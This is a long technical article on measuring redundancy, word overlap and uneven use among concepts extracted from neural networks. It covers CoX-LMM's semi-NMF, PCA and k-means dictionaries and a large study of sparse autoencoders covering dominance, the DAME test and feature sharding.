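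Word overlap has the same problem as the mean pairwise cosine because both average over all pairs. Suppose a dictionary of 20 concepts consists of ten pairs of exact duplicates, and concepts from different pairs share no words. Each concept shares all its words with one of the 19 others, so the overlap is 1/19, or 0.053. If instead every concept has seven words, including "dog", and no other word appears twice, the overlap is 1/7, or 0.143. The second dictionary scores worse even though it has no duplicates.

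Researchers had already noticed this problem in topic models, which sort documents into themes and describe each theme by its most typical words. *Improving Neural Topic Models using Knowledge Distillation* (2020) points out that one common measure gives a topic the same score whether all its words reappear in a single other topic or each reappears in a different one. The formula above has the same flaw. In a dictionary of 20 concepts, a concept whose five words all recur in one other list is a duplicate, and its overlap is (5/5)/19, or 1/19. A concept whose five words each recur in a different list is not a duplicate, but its overlap is 5 × (1/5)/19, which is also 1/19.

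### The CoX-LMM experiment

The main experiment used DePALM, a captioning model in which an image encoder converts the picture to vectors, a small connecting network compresses these to ten, and the language model OPT-6.7B writes the caption. Only the connecting network learned from captioning data. The images came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with five human captions each. Parekh and colleagues extracted concepts from vectors at layer 31 of the language model's 32 layers. They chose 20 concepts because this was about the smallest number that halved semi-NMF's reconstruction error.

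They compared PCA, k-means and semi-NMF with a simple baseline that uses the 20 recorded vectors with the largest norm as its dictionary and assigns each new image to the nearest one.

Lists of random words would also have low word overlap, so Parekh and colleagues checked whether a concept's words describe the images that activate it. They used CLIPScore, which measures how well a text fits an image. It is based on CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to convert images and texts to vectors, so that the vectors for an image and its caption point in similar directions. CLIPScore is 2.5 times the cosine between the image and text vectors, or zero if the cosine is negative.

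For each test image, Parekh and colleagues found the concept with the strongest activation, joined up to ten of its grounded words with commas, and computed the CLIPScore between this text and the image. They used only the strongest concept because k-means and the largest-norm baseline assign each image to a single concept. For comparison, they scored random words and the human captions.

The results for "dog", "cat" and the average of 30 further nouns were:

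| Dictionary | Overlap, "dog" | CLIPScore, "dog" | Overlap, "cat" | CLIPScore, "cat" | Overlap, 30 nouns | CLIPScore, 30 nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.004 | 0.559 | 0.000 | 0.541 | 0.050 | 0.547 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.086 | 0.610 | 0.146 | 0.627 | 0.156 | 0.631 |
| K-means | 0.501 | 0.599 | 0.500 | 0.608 | 0.452 | 0.637 |
| Largest-norm vectors | 0.371 | 0.546 | 0.452 | 0.589 | 0.443 | 0.626 |
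| Random words | – | 0.519 | – | 0.539 | – | 0.516 |
| Human captions | – | 0.783 | – | 0.798 | – | 0.763 |

In the k-means dictionaries for the 30 nouns, a concept shares an average of 45% of its words with another concept, because each cluster centre is an average of vectors that all lead the model to write the same noun. Semi-NMF concepts share about a third as much. PCA concepts share only 5%, which shows that perpendicular vectors can still decode to some of the same words.

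The CLIPScores differ more than they appear to, because random words already score 0.516 for the 30 nouns and human captions score only 0.763. PCA covers 13% of the distance between these two scores, the largest-norm baseline 45%, semi-NMF 47% and k-means 49%. PCA's words therefore describe the images only slightly better than random words do, and the other three methods are nearly tied.

DePALM's image encoder comes from CLIP, which could inflate the CLIPScores. To test this, Parekh and colleagues ran semi-NMF on two versions of DePALM with other encoders, one trained to classify images and the other to fill in hidden parts of them. The CLIPScores for "dog" were 0.611 and 0.602, compared with 0.610 for the original, so the match between words and images does not depend on the model having a CLIP encoder.

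Parekh and colleagues report overlap separately for eight nouns and three two-word terms, such as "cell phone". For all eleven, PCA had the lowest overlap, and semi-NMF had less than k-means. The gap between k-means and semi-NMF was largest for "stop sign", where the overlap was 0.704 for k-means and 0.109 for semi-NMF.

They also tested LLaVA, a popular open model whose language model had further training on images and text together:

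| Dictionary, on LLaVA | Overlap, "dog" | CLIPScore, "dog" | Overlap, "cat" | CLIPScore, "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.008 | – | 0.013 | – |
| Semi-NMF | 0.149 | 0.595 | 0.166 | 0.621 |
| K-means | 0.429 | – | 0.554 | – |
| Largest-norm vectors | 0.435 | 0.567 | 0.479 | 0.625 |
| Random words | – | 0.537 | – | 0.536 |

The pattern of overlap is the same on LLaVA as on DePALM. However, Parekh and colleagues report no CLIPScores for PCA or k-means on LLaVA, so the evidence that semi-NMF's words fit images better than PCA's comes only from DePALM.

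#### The effect of dictionary size

Parekh and colleagues also varied the number of semi-NMF concepts for "dog" and "cat" from 10 to 50. The CLIPScore stayed high, dropping slightly only for very small dictionaries, while word overlap generally fell as the dictionary grew. They conclude that the method can handle larger dictionaries without producing worse concepts, although people then have more concepts to read.

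The falling overlap is weaker evidence for this than it seems. If every concept has one exact duplicate and shares no other words, the average overlap is 1/9, or 0.11, in a dictionary of 10 concepts, but only 1/49, or 0.02, in a dictionary of 50, even though half of the entries are redundant in both. To test whether larger dictionaries contain fewer duplicates, we would need to measure each concept's highest overlap with any other, as the mean highest cosine does for angles.

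### Whether semi-NMF gives the best balance

Parekh and colleagues conclude that semi-NMF "strikes the best balance" between usefulness and distinctness. They base this on comparisons with k-means and PCA, and the evidence for the two comparisons is quite different.

K-means matches images about as well as semi-NMF does. Its CLIPScore was higher for five of the eight nouns with separate results, and its average was higher across the 30 further nouns. Parekh and colleagues found that only two of the eight differences were statistically significant. Semi-NMF did better for "cat" (0.627 compared with 0.608), and k-means did better for "cake" (0.657 compared with 0.628).

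They also compared the grounded words with the human captions. They had a language model write phrases from the words, then used BERTScore, which compares the meanings of two texts, to find the phrase closest to a caption. Semi-NMF and k-means again differed significantly for only two of the eight nouns, and each method did better on one. Semi-NMF's advantage over k-means therefore comes entirely from its lower word overlap.

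Semi-NMF's advantage over PCA is its better match with images. Its CLIPScore was significantly higher for all eight nouns, although PCA had less overlap for each of them.

To decide which dictionary is most balanced overall, we need some way to trade overlap against match. Parekh and colleagues don't combine the two into one number, but researchers who study topic models sometimes combine similar measures. *S³* (2024) multiplies a topic model's coherence, meaning how closely the words within each topic are related, by its diversity, meaning how few words the topics share, and takes the square root. The equivalent for a concept dictionary would be

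balance = √(match × (1 − overlap))

If we use the CLIPScore as the match, the results depend heavily on its high starting point. Lists of random words with no overlap would score 0.72 for the 30 nouns, which is better than k-means. We can correct this by rescaling the CLIPScore so that random words get 0 and human captions get 1:

| Dictionary, average of 30 nouns | Balance with the raw CLIPScore | Balance with the rescaled CLIPScore |
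|---|---|---|
| Semi-NMF | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| PCA | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| K-means | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Largest-norm vectors | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Semi-NMF ranks first both times, which supports the conclusion of Parekh and colleagues. But PCA drops from a close second to last, so these figures don't show whether PCA or k-means is the better alternative. Someone who cares much more about the match than overlap could also reasonably prefer k-means to semi-NMF.

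#### Two reasons for caution about the match

The noun can raise both overlap and CLIPScore. A list that contains "dog" fits almost any picture of a dog, so the common words that make k-means concepts overlap may also explain some of their good match with the images. A fairer test would remove the noun and its close variants from every list and recompute both scores, to show whether the remaining words, such as "black" or "running", fit the particular images that activate the concept. Semi-NMF would probably do well, since its words fit the images and few of them recur across concepts.

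PCA's match may be too low for a different reason, although this is an inference from how CoX-LMM works that Parekh and colleagues did not test. PCA activations can be negative, and CoX-LMM ranks concepts by the absolute value of their activations but decodes each concept vector only in the positive direction. If a PCA vector points towards hot dogs and away from puppies, a photograph of a puppy could have a large negative activation on it. CoX-LMM might then choose that vector as the photograph's strongest concept and describe the puppy with the words "bun" and "mustard".

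Semi-NMF and k-means don't have this problem because their activations are never negative. For PCA, a researcher could reverse the vector before decoding it whenever the activation is negative. This would probably raise PCA's CLIPScore, but each vector would then have two word lists, and the reported overlap covers only one of them. Until someone tests PCA this way, semi-NMF's lead over it is less certain than the significance tests suggest.

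#### Later use of the measure

Several of the researchers who compared these methods by word overlap in 2024 used the measure again in 2025 for a different purpose. In *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues studied how the concepts in LLaVA change when the model is trained further on descriptions of places, colours or sentiments. They matched each concept from the original model with its closest counterpart in the retrained one and computed the share of grounded words that the two had in common. The higher the share, the less the concept had changed.

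Khayatan and colleagues extracted concepts with k-means because it is simple and its clusters are easy to add and subtract, although they mention that PCA gives concepts with little word overlap. For "bus", they displayed only words that appeared in fewer than five concepts, which removed terms such as "bus" and "vehicle". This filter makes the k-means concepts easier to tell apart and suggests that much of their overlap comes from a few common words. But they didn't repeat the comparison with semi-NMF, so their work doesn't confirm or challenge the 2024 result.

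### What shared words can miss

Word overlap counts only exact matches, so it misses synonyms. Two concepts described by the words "tiny" and "small" have an overlap of zero, although a reader would take them for the same concept. Even "dog" and "dogs" count as different words. A dictionary can therefore have low overlap and still describe the same thing in many ways.

Word overlap can also be too strict, because one word can have several meanings. *Improving Neural Topic Models using Knowledge Distillation* gives the example of "parent", which can be typical of both a topic about caring for children and one about caring for elderly parents. These topics are clearly different, and it is useful that the word appears in both. A concept for pets and one for street food might also both include "dog", the second because of "hot dog".

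It is also hard to judge whether an overlap is low, because Parekh and colleagues compared only the four dictionaries and didn't report the overlap expected by chance. If two concepts drew their words at random from the same pool of N words, the expected overlap would be the length of a list divided by N. With lists of 10 words and a pool of 100 words related to dogs, it would be 0.10, slightly higher than semi-NMF's 0.086 for "dog". With a pool of 1,000 words, it would be 0.01. We don't know how large the pool is. One could estimate chance overlap by decoding random mixtures of the recorded "dog" vectors and measuring how many words they share.

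The word lists are also short, since they come from only 15 tokens and the filter often leaves fewer. For a concept with four grounded words, each word shared with another concept adds 0.25 to the shared fraction. Words ranked sixteenth or lower don't count, even if they score nearly as high as the fifteenth. Parekh and colleagues don't report how the overlap changes with 10 or 50 tokens, which would be an easy way to check how much the cutoff matters.

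A more basic limitation is that the decoding works only in late layers. Parekh and colleagues measured how well each concept's decoded words fit the five images that activate it most, for every layer of DePALM's language model. In early layers, the words fit no better than random words, and the fit began to improve noticeably between layers 20 and 25. However, the images that activated different concepts often formed clearly separate groups even in earlier layers, so the concepts there may already be distinct in ways that can't be seen from their decoded words. A low word overlap in an early layer could just mean that the words are nearly random.

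Even in a late layer, the words associated with a concept don't always match the images that activate it. Parekh and colleagues labelled about 160 test images of dogs by hand and examined four concepts from the "dog" dictionary. Among the images that activated a concept to more than half its maximum, the proportion showing what it was supposed to represent was 100% for "hot dog", 93% for "black dog", 76% for "brown or orange dog" and 50% for "bulldog", which was also active on toy dogs.

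The brown-dog concept was sometimes active on dark-coloured dogs, although neither its words nor its top five images suggested this. It may therefore be active on some of the same images as the black-dog concept. The two concepts' word lists would still look distinct, since they use different colour words.

### Comparing meanings instead of exact words

Researchers who work on topic models have developed several alternatives to counting exact matches, and most would be easy to apply to grounded words.

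*LLM Reading Tea Leaves* (2024) handles synonyms with WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets with the same meaning. Two words match if they share any set, as "bus" and "coach" do. The paper also describes a more flexible version that uses word embeddings, which are vectors that place words with similar meanings close together. This version pairs up the words of two lists and adds up the similarities. *Topics in the Haystack* (2023) also compares topics using word embeddings, for example by averaging the vectors of each topic's words.

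Other measures also count exact words, but in different ways. The score in *Pre-training is a Hot Topic* (2020) penalizes two topics more when the words they share are near the top of their lists, whereas word position makes no difference in the formula of Parekh and colleagues. *A Survey on Neural Topic Models* (2024) proposes counting repeated pairs of words. In the invented dictionary above, "black dog" and "brown dog" share only the word "dog", so no pair repeats and all three concepts would score as fully distinct. If both concepts also had the word "puppy", the pair "dog" and "puppy" would count as a repetition. Counting pairs seems well suited to dictionaries about a single noun, where almost every concept might reasonably include that noun.

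The embedding measures may be less suitable. Words such as "black" and "brown" have similar embeddings because people use them in similar sentences, but they distinguish a concept for black dogs from one for brown dogs. *LLM Reading Tea Leaves* gives "puppy" and "dog" as an example of words for the same or a similar concept. Treating those two words as equivalent may be sensible for sorting news articles, but it could hide a useful distinction in a dictionary that splits "dog" into 20 concepts.

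#### Comparing example images

We can also compare concepts using images, without decoding the concepts into words. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, represent each component of a network by the images that activate it most. They crop each image to the part that matters for the activation, convert the crops to vectors with a model such as CLIP, and average about 30 of these vectors. The average represents what the component responds to, and the cosine similarity between two components' averages measures how similar they are in meaning.

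Dreyer and colleagues measure redundancy by finding the highest cosine similarity between each concept's average image vector and any other concept's, then averaging these values across concepts. The score therefore compares what activates the concepts instead of the directions they add to the network. It can also detect duplicates that a word-overlap score would hide by averaging. They applied it mainly to individual neurons, but it works equally well for dictionary entries.

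More than 200 people recruited online compared components by their example images, as a check on whether the cosines match human judgement. The computed similarities correlated with people's answers at above 0.74, and those from newer versions of CLIP matched the answers better than those from older ones. Because the participants judged the similarity of components and not the redundancy of a whole network, the study validates the redundancy score only indirectly, but there is no comparable test for word overlap.

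Dreyer and colleagues also found that training choices change redundancy. Dropout, which switches off random components during training, made the components of one image classifier more redundant. This makes sense because a network with several copies of a concept can still use it when one copy is off. Penalising the total activation, as SAEs do, made components less redundant.

Comparing concepts by their example images can make different concepts look redundant. In the invented dictionary of dog photographs, "long hair" and "playing" are active on the same images, so their average image vectors would be nearly identical. If every image in a dataset contains a dog, all the averages will be fairly similar, and a high redundancy score may reflect the dataset more than the concepts. The similarity between averages of randomly chosen dog images would be a useful baseline.

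#### Comparing written descriptions

Another option is to have a language model describe each concept and then use embeddings to compare the descriptions. This avoids relying on a few decoded tokens, and it works for text as well as images. Zhang and Wang used such descriptions to check whether SAE concepts with similar decoder vectors also have similar meanings, and found a moderate correlation. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses embeddings to test whether SAE concepts in LLaVA-NeXT, a model that can answer questions about images, keep the same descriptions when the images come from another dataset. This comparison doesn't show how redundant the dictionary is.

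Descriptions are another source of error, because a vague description can make different concepts look alike. If a language model describes two concepts as "words related to animals", the concepts may be duplicates, or the description may leave out what separates them.

All these measures also rely on the assumption that a network uses concepts with similar meanings in similar ways, which Dreyer and colleagues caution against. Zebra stripes and striped boarfish stripes look alike to a person, so separate concepts for them would have similar images and probably similar descriptions. But a classifier that has to tell the two animals apart might use one concept as evidence for "zebra" and the other as evidence for "boarfish", in which case merging the concepts would remove information the classifier needs.

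## The view that overlap must be weighed by how much each concept is used

Most measures of overlap count every concept in a dictionary equally, although some concepts are active on nearly every input and others hardly ever. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 concepts, and five pairs of exact duplicates account for 60% of all activation. If every other concept has a cosine of 0.1 with its nearest neighbour, the mean highest cosine is (10 × 1 + 990 × 0.1)/1,000, or about 0.11, which suggests very little redundancy. But someone who used this dictionary to explain a network would often come across the duplicates. If we weight each concept by its share of the activation, the mean rises to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64.

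### How to measure use

The simplest measure is firing frequency, the share of inputs on which a concept is active. For a language model, an input is usually one token in its context. We can also average the strength of the activation over all inputs. Neither measure shows how much a concept contributes to a particular input, since an activation of 2 could be most of the total for one input and a small part of it for another. Zhang and Wang therefore use dominance, which is concept i's share of the total activation on input x:

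ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / (|f₁(x)| + |f₂(x)| + … + |fₘ(x)|)

Averaging this over inputs gives the concept's mean dominance. The three measures can disagree, as they do for the invented dictionary of dog photographs:

| Concept | Activations on A, B, C, D | Firing frequency | Mean activation | Mean dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long hair | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| Small | 0, 0, 2, 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
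| Playing | 1, 3, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 |

"Playing" has the highest mean activation, but "small" is the most dominant because it is the only active concept in two of the four photographs. Dominance is only meaningful if the concept vectors have similar lengths, since a longer vector needs a smaller activation to make the same contribution.

A concept that is never or almost never active is dead. The number of dead concepts in a dictionary depends heavily on the definition. Bricken and colleagues counted a concept as dead if it had not fired for 10 million tokens. Zhang and Wang tested SAEs on about 122,000 tokens and found that almost every concept fired at least once. When they counted concepts as dead if they fired on fewer than one token in 1,000, the median share of dead concepts ranged from almost none to about 80%, depending on the type of SAE. A small sample can also make a rare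 concept look dead. For example, a concept that fires once in 100,000 tokens will probably not fire in a sample of 12,000.

To summarise how evenly a dictionary uses its concepts, we can calculate the effective number of concepts. If pᵢ is concept i's share of the total use, this is the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

effective number = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The diversity of a dictionary's use can be measured by the exponential of the entropy of its concepts' usage shares. This is the formula for effective rank, with usage shares in place of the singular values, and ecologists also use it to measure species diversity. If k concepts have equal shares, the result is k, and if one concept accounts for all the use, it is 1. For example, if four concepts have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 3 × 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.94, and e^0.94 is about 2.6. The dictionary is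 therefore as diverse in its use as one with 2.6 equally used concepts.

Zhang and Wang use a related measure for single inputs. They count how many of the strongest concepts it takes to reach 75% or 95% of the total activation. With the shares above, it takes two concepts to reach 75% and all four to reach 95%.

Duplicates can improve this score. If we split the concept with a share of 0.7 into seven identical entries of 0.1 each, the effective number rises from 2.6 to 10, although the dictionary still has only four different concepts. We therefore need to measure both use and overlap, and to check whether the most used concepts are the ones that overlap.

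### A survey of over 600 SAEs

Zhang and Wang carried out the largest study of this question. They start from five criteria for a good dictionary:

- No two entries represent the same concept.
- The dictionary covers all the concepts that the layer represents.
- Each entry represents only one concept.
- No entry is dead.
- Only a few entries are active on each input.

The first four criteria follow from their ideal of a one-to-one match between entries and concepts. The fifth is included because nobody could understand an explanation with a thousand terms, even if every term were clear. They consider all five necessary but not sufficient, since a dictionary could meet them without showing how later layers use its concepts. The criteria can also conflict in practice. Across 246 SAEs, those that better preserved the language model's predictions tended to have less interpretable concepts, with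 a correlation of −0.66.

Researchers can measure coverage, dead entries and the number of active concepts for a dictionary as a whole. But they must check whether a concept has a single meaning one concept at a time, and check redundancy pair by pair, so scoring the whole dictionary on either property requires combining many results. Zhang and Wang argue that if these results are weighted equally, the score mostly reflects concepts that hardly affect the reconstruction.

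They tested seven types of SAE, with about 4,000 to 131,000 concepts each. They trained 162 of the SAEs themselves and took the rest from public collections. The language models were mostly small, with 70 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

In the median SAE, the ten concepts that fired most often accounted for 7.8% of the activation on an average input, and the top 30 for 13.0%. If an SAE with 16,384 concepts used them all equally, any ten would account for only 0.06%. In some SAEs the top ten accounted for over 30%, and in the most extreme a single concept accounted for about 60%. In the median SAE, 3.3% of the concepts provided half of the total activation.

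Zhang and Wang expected that allowing fewer active concepts per input would spread activation more evenly across concepts, but they often found the opposite. In the SAEs they trained on GPT-2 Small, the top ten concepts were more dominant at higher sparsity in 17 of 18 combinations of SAE type and size, although they tested each combination at only three sparsity settings. Part of this increase is arithmetic. If 100 concepts are equally active on an input, each has 1% of the activation, but if only 20 are active, each has 5%. A concept that is active on every input therefore becomes more dominant when fewer others are active, even if its own activation doesn't change.

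### Whether dominant concepts have clear meanings

To find out whether the most dominant concepts are easy to interpret, Zhang and Wang designed a test called DAME. They first rank the concepts of an SAE by mean dominance, leaving out those that fire in fewer than 80 text sequences, and divide them into four equal groups. They then sample 20 concepts from each group and test each concept in three steps:

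1. A language model, Mistral-7B, reads the 20 sequences that activate the concept most, with the most active token in each, and writes a one-sentence explanation. It does not get the activation values.
2. Zhang and Wang sort the remaining sequences into groups with high, medium and low activation.
3. Mistral-7B gets the explanation and one sequence from each group, and ranks the three sequences by how strongly they should activate the concept. It does this 20 times with different sequences.

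The score is the share of questions in which all three sequences are in the right order. Guessing would score about 17%, because three sequences have six possible orders.

Earlier tests usually checked only whether a model could predict if a concept would fire on a text. This doesn't work well for rare concepts. Suppose a concept fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, but its explanation mentions only Socrates. A random sample of text will probably contain neither, so a model that always predicts "does not fire" will always be right, and the faulty explanation will look perfect. The same problem arises in reverse for a concept that fires almost everywhere. DAME avoids this by taking examples from across each concept's range.

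On average, the most dominant quarter scored 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the other three quarters. The dominant quarter did worse in 65.2% of the SAEs. The difference is highly significant statistically but small, and it varies considerably between types of SAE:

| Type of SAE | How it limits activation | Median active concepts | Score of the dominant quarter | Difference from the rest, in points |
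|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Keeps the highest activations in a whole batch of inputs | 49 | 61.5% | −5.9 |
| Matryoshka | Does the same with nested dictionaries | 50 | 61.6% | −4.0 |
| TopK | Keeps the k highest activations for each input | 100 | 59.2% | −5.1 |
| P-anneal | Changes the form of the penalty during training | 292 | 67.1% | −3.2 |
| Standard | Penalises the sum of the activations | 354 | 60.5% | −1.1 |
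| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each concept | 682 | 58.7% | +1.1 |
| Gated | Decides separately whether a concept is active and how strongly | 1,383 | 60.8% | +1.7 |

The results for JumpReLU and gated SAEs are not significant. In the table, the gap nearly disappears when hundreds of concepts are active at once, which may explain the variation. Zhang and Wang similarly argue that the median gated SAE activates more concepts per input than the layer has dimensions, so each concept's share is tiny and ranking by dominance means little. When they trained JumpReLU SAEs on artificial data with controlled sparsity, the gap appeared in all 15.

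The gap also depends on the language model. It was largest, at 6.3 points, for one set of SAEs trained on the small model Pythia-160M. In the SAEs that Zhang and Wang trained on GPT-2 Small, the dominant quarter scored 2.7 points higher than the rest.

#### How well the result holds up

Zhang and Wang checked several other possible causes of the gap. One was that dominant concepts might have meanings too complicated to fit into a short sentence. To test this, they raised the suggested length of explanations on 28 SAEs from 15 words to 30 and then 60, but the gap stayed between 4.1 and 4.8 points.

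Dominant concepts also tend to fire more often, so each one was paired with a less dominant concept from the same SAE that fired about as often. The gap was 1.6 points before this matching and 2.0 to 2.5 points after it, depending on how close the match had to be. Firing frequency therefore doesn't explain the gap, although the paired concepts could still differ in subject matter.

They also repeated the test on six SAEs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol writing the explanations, ranking the sequences, or doing both. The dominant quarter did worse on average in every combination, but the gap ranged from 3 to 19 points, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

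DAME itself was tested on 80 invented concepts with known rules, each with two explanations. One explanation was correct, and the other swapped the cases of high and medium activation. DAME gave the correct explanation a higher score for all 80 concepts. A test that predicts activation on a scale did so for 67, and yes-or-no tests of whether a concept fires did so for at most 22. This comparison favours DAME because it tests exactly the distinction that DAME measures. On two real SAEs where DAME found gaps of 9.5 and 11.8 points, a yes-or-no test on the same concepts found almost no gap. The explanations of dominant concepts may therefore predict when those concepts fire but not how strongly.

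Artificial data also remove the need for a language model as judge. Zhang and Wang trained 105 SAEs on activations built from 128 known concepts. If an SAE concept has a single meaning, it should correlate much more strongly with one known concept than with any other. The gap between the best and second-best correlation was significantly smaller for the dominant quarter in 71 of the 105 SAEs. But the best correlation was also higher for dominant concepts (0.45 compared with 0.27). Dominant concepts seem to follow one known concept fairly closely while also responding to others, so whether they are worse than the rest depends partly on the measure.

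The evidence from larger models is weaker. In SAEs for three Qwen3 models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the dominant quarter did worse in only 42%, 50% and 42% of cases, about what we would expect if dominance made no difference. The figure was 75% for SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. So we can't assume that the most dominant concepts are generally the least clear.

### Near-duplicates among dominant concepts

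The evidence on redundancy is stronger. Zhang and Wang count two concepts as near-duplicates if their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. They first remove concepts that never fire in their sample, because the vectors of unused concepts often stay close to their random starting values and can resemble one another for reasons unrelated to meaning.

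For each SAE, they then divide the average number of near-duplicates of a dominant concept by the average for all active concepts. The median ratio was 1.64 (95% confidence interval 1.51 to 1.74). For example, if the active concepts in an SAE average 0.5 near-duplicates each, a ratio of 1.64 means that those in the dominant quarter average 0.82. The ratio was above 1 in 71.5% of the SAEs.

A threshold of 0.7 is somewhat arbitrary, so Zhang and Wang also tried values from 0.6 to 0.9. In a separate analysis that counted only pairs within the same quarter, the dominant quarter had the most near-duplicates in 72% to 83% of SAEs at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9.

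The most extreme cases were standard SAEs with 65,536 concepts, trained on a tiny model of children's stories. In these, 99% of the near-duplicate pairs within a quarter belonged to the dominant quarter. JumpReLU SAEs with 16,384 concepts for GPT-2 Small had over a million such pairs, but only 0.5% belonged to the dominant quarter. A user can't know which pattern an SAE has without checking it.

#### Why they compare decoder vectors

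Zhang and Wang give two arguments for measuring redundancy with decoder vectors instead of encoder vectors.

An encoder vector's direction partly reflects the need for its concept to fire rarely. A transformer's activation vectors cluster around a common average direction, so a concept whose encoder vector pointed that way would fire on almost everything. Training for sparsity therefore pushes encoder vectors towards right angles with the average. Across the SAEs in the study, a concept's encoder and decoder vectors were typically 24 to 50 degrees apart.

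The second argument is that training already discourages duplicate encoders. If two concepts have the same encoder, they always fire together and equally strongly. A single concept whose decoder vector is the sum of theirs would give the same reconstruction with a lower penalty. The standard objective does not directly discourage similar decoder vectors.

When two concepts are active together, merging them into one can reduce the standard penalty on the sum of the activations. The size of the reduction depends on the angle between their decoder vectors. Suppose all decoder vectors have length 1 and both concepts have an activation of 1, for a total of 2. If the vectors are perpendicular, their sum has length √2, so one concept with an activation of 1.41 can replace both. If the vectors are identical, the replacement needs an activation of 2, so the penalty doesn't fall. The standard penalty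 therefore doesn't discourage exact duplicates, but a limit on the number of active concepts, as in a top-k SAE, does.

Decoder vectors also reflect meaning to some extent. For 95,206 pairs of concepts from 136 SAEs, Zhang and Wang found a rank correlation of 0.42 between the cosine of the decoder vectors and the similarity of the concepts' written descriptions. The correlation was positive in 130 of the SAEs. This supports using decoder cosine as a rough guide to meaning, but a correlation of 0.42 leaves many pairs with similar vectors but different descriptions, or the reverse.

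Comparing only decoder vectors can also miss part of what a concept does. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat each concept as a pair of vectors, an encoder and a decoder, either of which can be meaningful on its own. They compared encoder vectors with a language model's input token vectors, and decoder vectors with the vectors it uses to score output tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, many concepts in early layers had encoders that matched a clear group of related tokens, such as variants of one word, but almost none had decoders that did. In late layers the pattern was reversed. Two early concepts could therefore respond to different words even though little about either word can be learned from their decoder vectors.

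### Feature sharding

Dominant concepts with similar decoder vectors often have different encoder vectors. Among near-duplicates, the average cosine between encoder vectors was 0.43 in the dominant quarter and 0.66 in the rest. In an extreme form of this, which Zhang and Wang call "feature sharding", two concepts add nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts.

For example, an SAE might split colour into two concepts, one for colour in descriptions of clothes and another for colour at the start of a sentence. Only one of them fires at a time, so the SAE still looks sparse, reconstructs the activations well and has no dead entries. But anyone who looked up the effect of colour on a prediction would find only the part from one context.

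Zhang and Wang examined in detail one pair of concepts from a 65,536-concept top-k SAE for Pythia-160M. One concept fires on the word "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". Their decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.74 and their encoder vectors a cosine of 0.21. In a sample of text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times.

To test whether the two concepts affect the model in the same way, Zhang and Wang wrote 20 unfinished phrases, such as "The committee's primary", and kept the 18 on which neither concept was active. They then added each decoder vector in turn, at the same strength, to the model's activations and measured the change in its score for "aim" as the next word. The first vector raised the score by an average of 0.56 and the second by 0.61. The cosine between the two lists of 18 changes was 0.94. Vectors from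 two control concepts, which fired equally often but pointed in other directions, raised the score by 0.47 less on average.

This shows that the two vectors can have similar effects, but the evidence covers only one word, which Zhang and Wang chose after exploring the pair's effects. The cosine of 0.94 is also weaker evidence than it seems because nearly all the changes were positive, and two lists of mostly positive numbers tend to have a high cosine even if their values don't rise and fall together. A stronger test would compare the effects on the model's whole vocabulary.

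To see how common this pattern is, Zhang and Wang sorted pairs by where they fired. They compared near-duplicates with pairs from the same SAEs that fired about as often but had a decoder cosine below 0.3:

| Where the two concepts fire | Near-duplicates | Pairs with a cosine below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly in the same places | 27.4% | 2.1% |
| One mostly within the other's places | 16.1% | 1.2% |
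| Mostly in separate places | 21.6% | 80.0% |
| Partly in the same places | 34.9% | 16.7% |

About a fifth of near-duplicates fire in separate places, but most unrelated pairs do too, so this alone doesn't show sharding. When Zhang and Wang also required clearly different encoders, only 3% to 4% of near-duplicates qualified as possible shards. Pairs in which one concept fires only where the other does are compatible with absorption, where a general concept fails to activate on some cases because a more specific one activates instead.

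People can also disagree about whether sharded concepts are redundant. In another pair from Pythia-160M, one concept fires on "they" and the other on "he" and "she". Their decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.76, but the two concepts never fired together in a new sample of text. Someone who wants one entry for third-person pronouns would call this a split concept, while someone studying grammar would want to keep singular and plural separate. The answer depends on how finely the user wants to divide concepts, which the cosine doesn't measure.

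### When uneven use is correct

A dictionary can use its concepts unevenly because the network does. A concept for "the" should fire far more often than one for Socrates, and forcing them to fire equally often would make at least one of them inaccurate.

The hardest cases are dense concepts, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) showed that these concepts reflect something in the network's activations, although many researchers had suspected that they were faults of SAE training. They trained an SAE on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense vectors from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned very few dense concepts. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of other concepts, the new SAE still learned many dense ones.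 This doesn't show that each dense concept has a clear meaning.

Dense concepts also tend to form opposite pairs. For most concepts that fire on more than 30% of tokens, the dictionary contains another whose encoder and decoder vectors both point in almost exactly the opposite direction. Since SAE activations can't be negative, each concept in a pair covers only one of the two directions along a line. Zhang and Wang keep the sign of the cosine, so these pairs don't contribute to their ratio of 1.64.

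Sun and colleagues identified six kinds of dense concept:

| Kind | What it follows | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | A rank correlation above 0.4 with that distance |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs between texts | Adding the vector steers the model's writing towards that topic |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which word comes next | Removing some of them changes how certain the model's predictions are |
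| Alphabet | The first letter of the next word | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes or suppresses share a first character |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word class predicts when it fires, with a score of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance |
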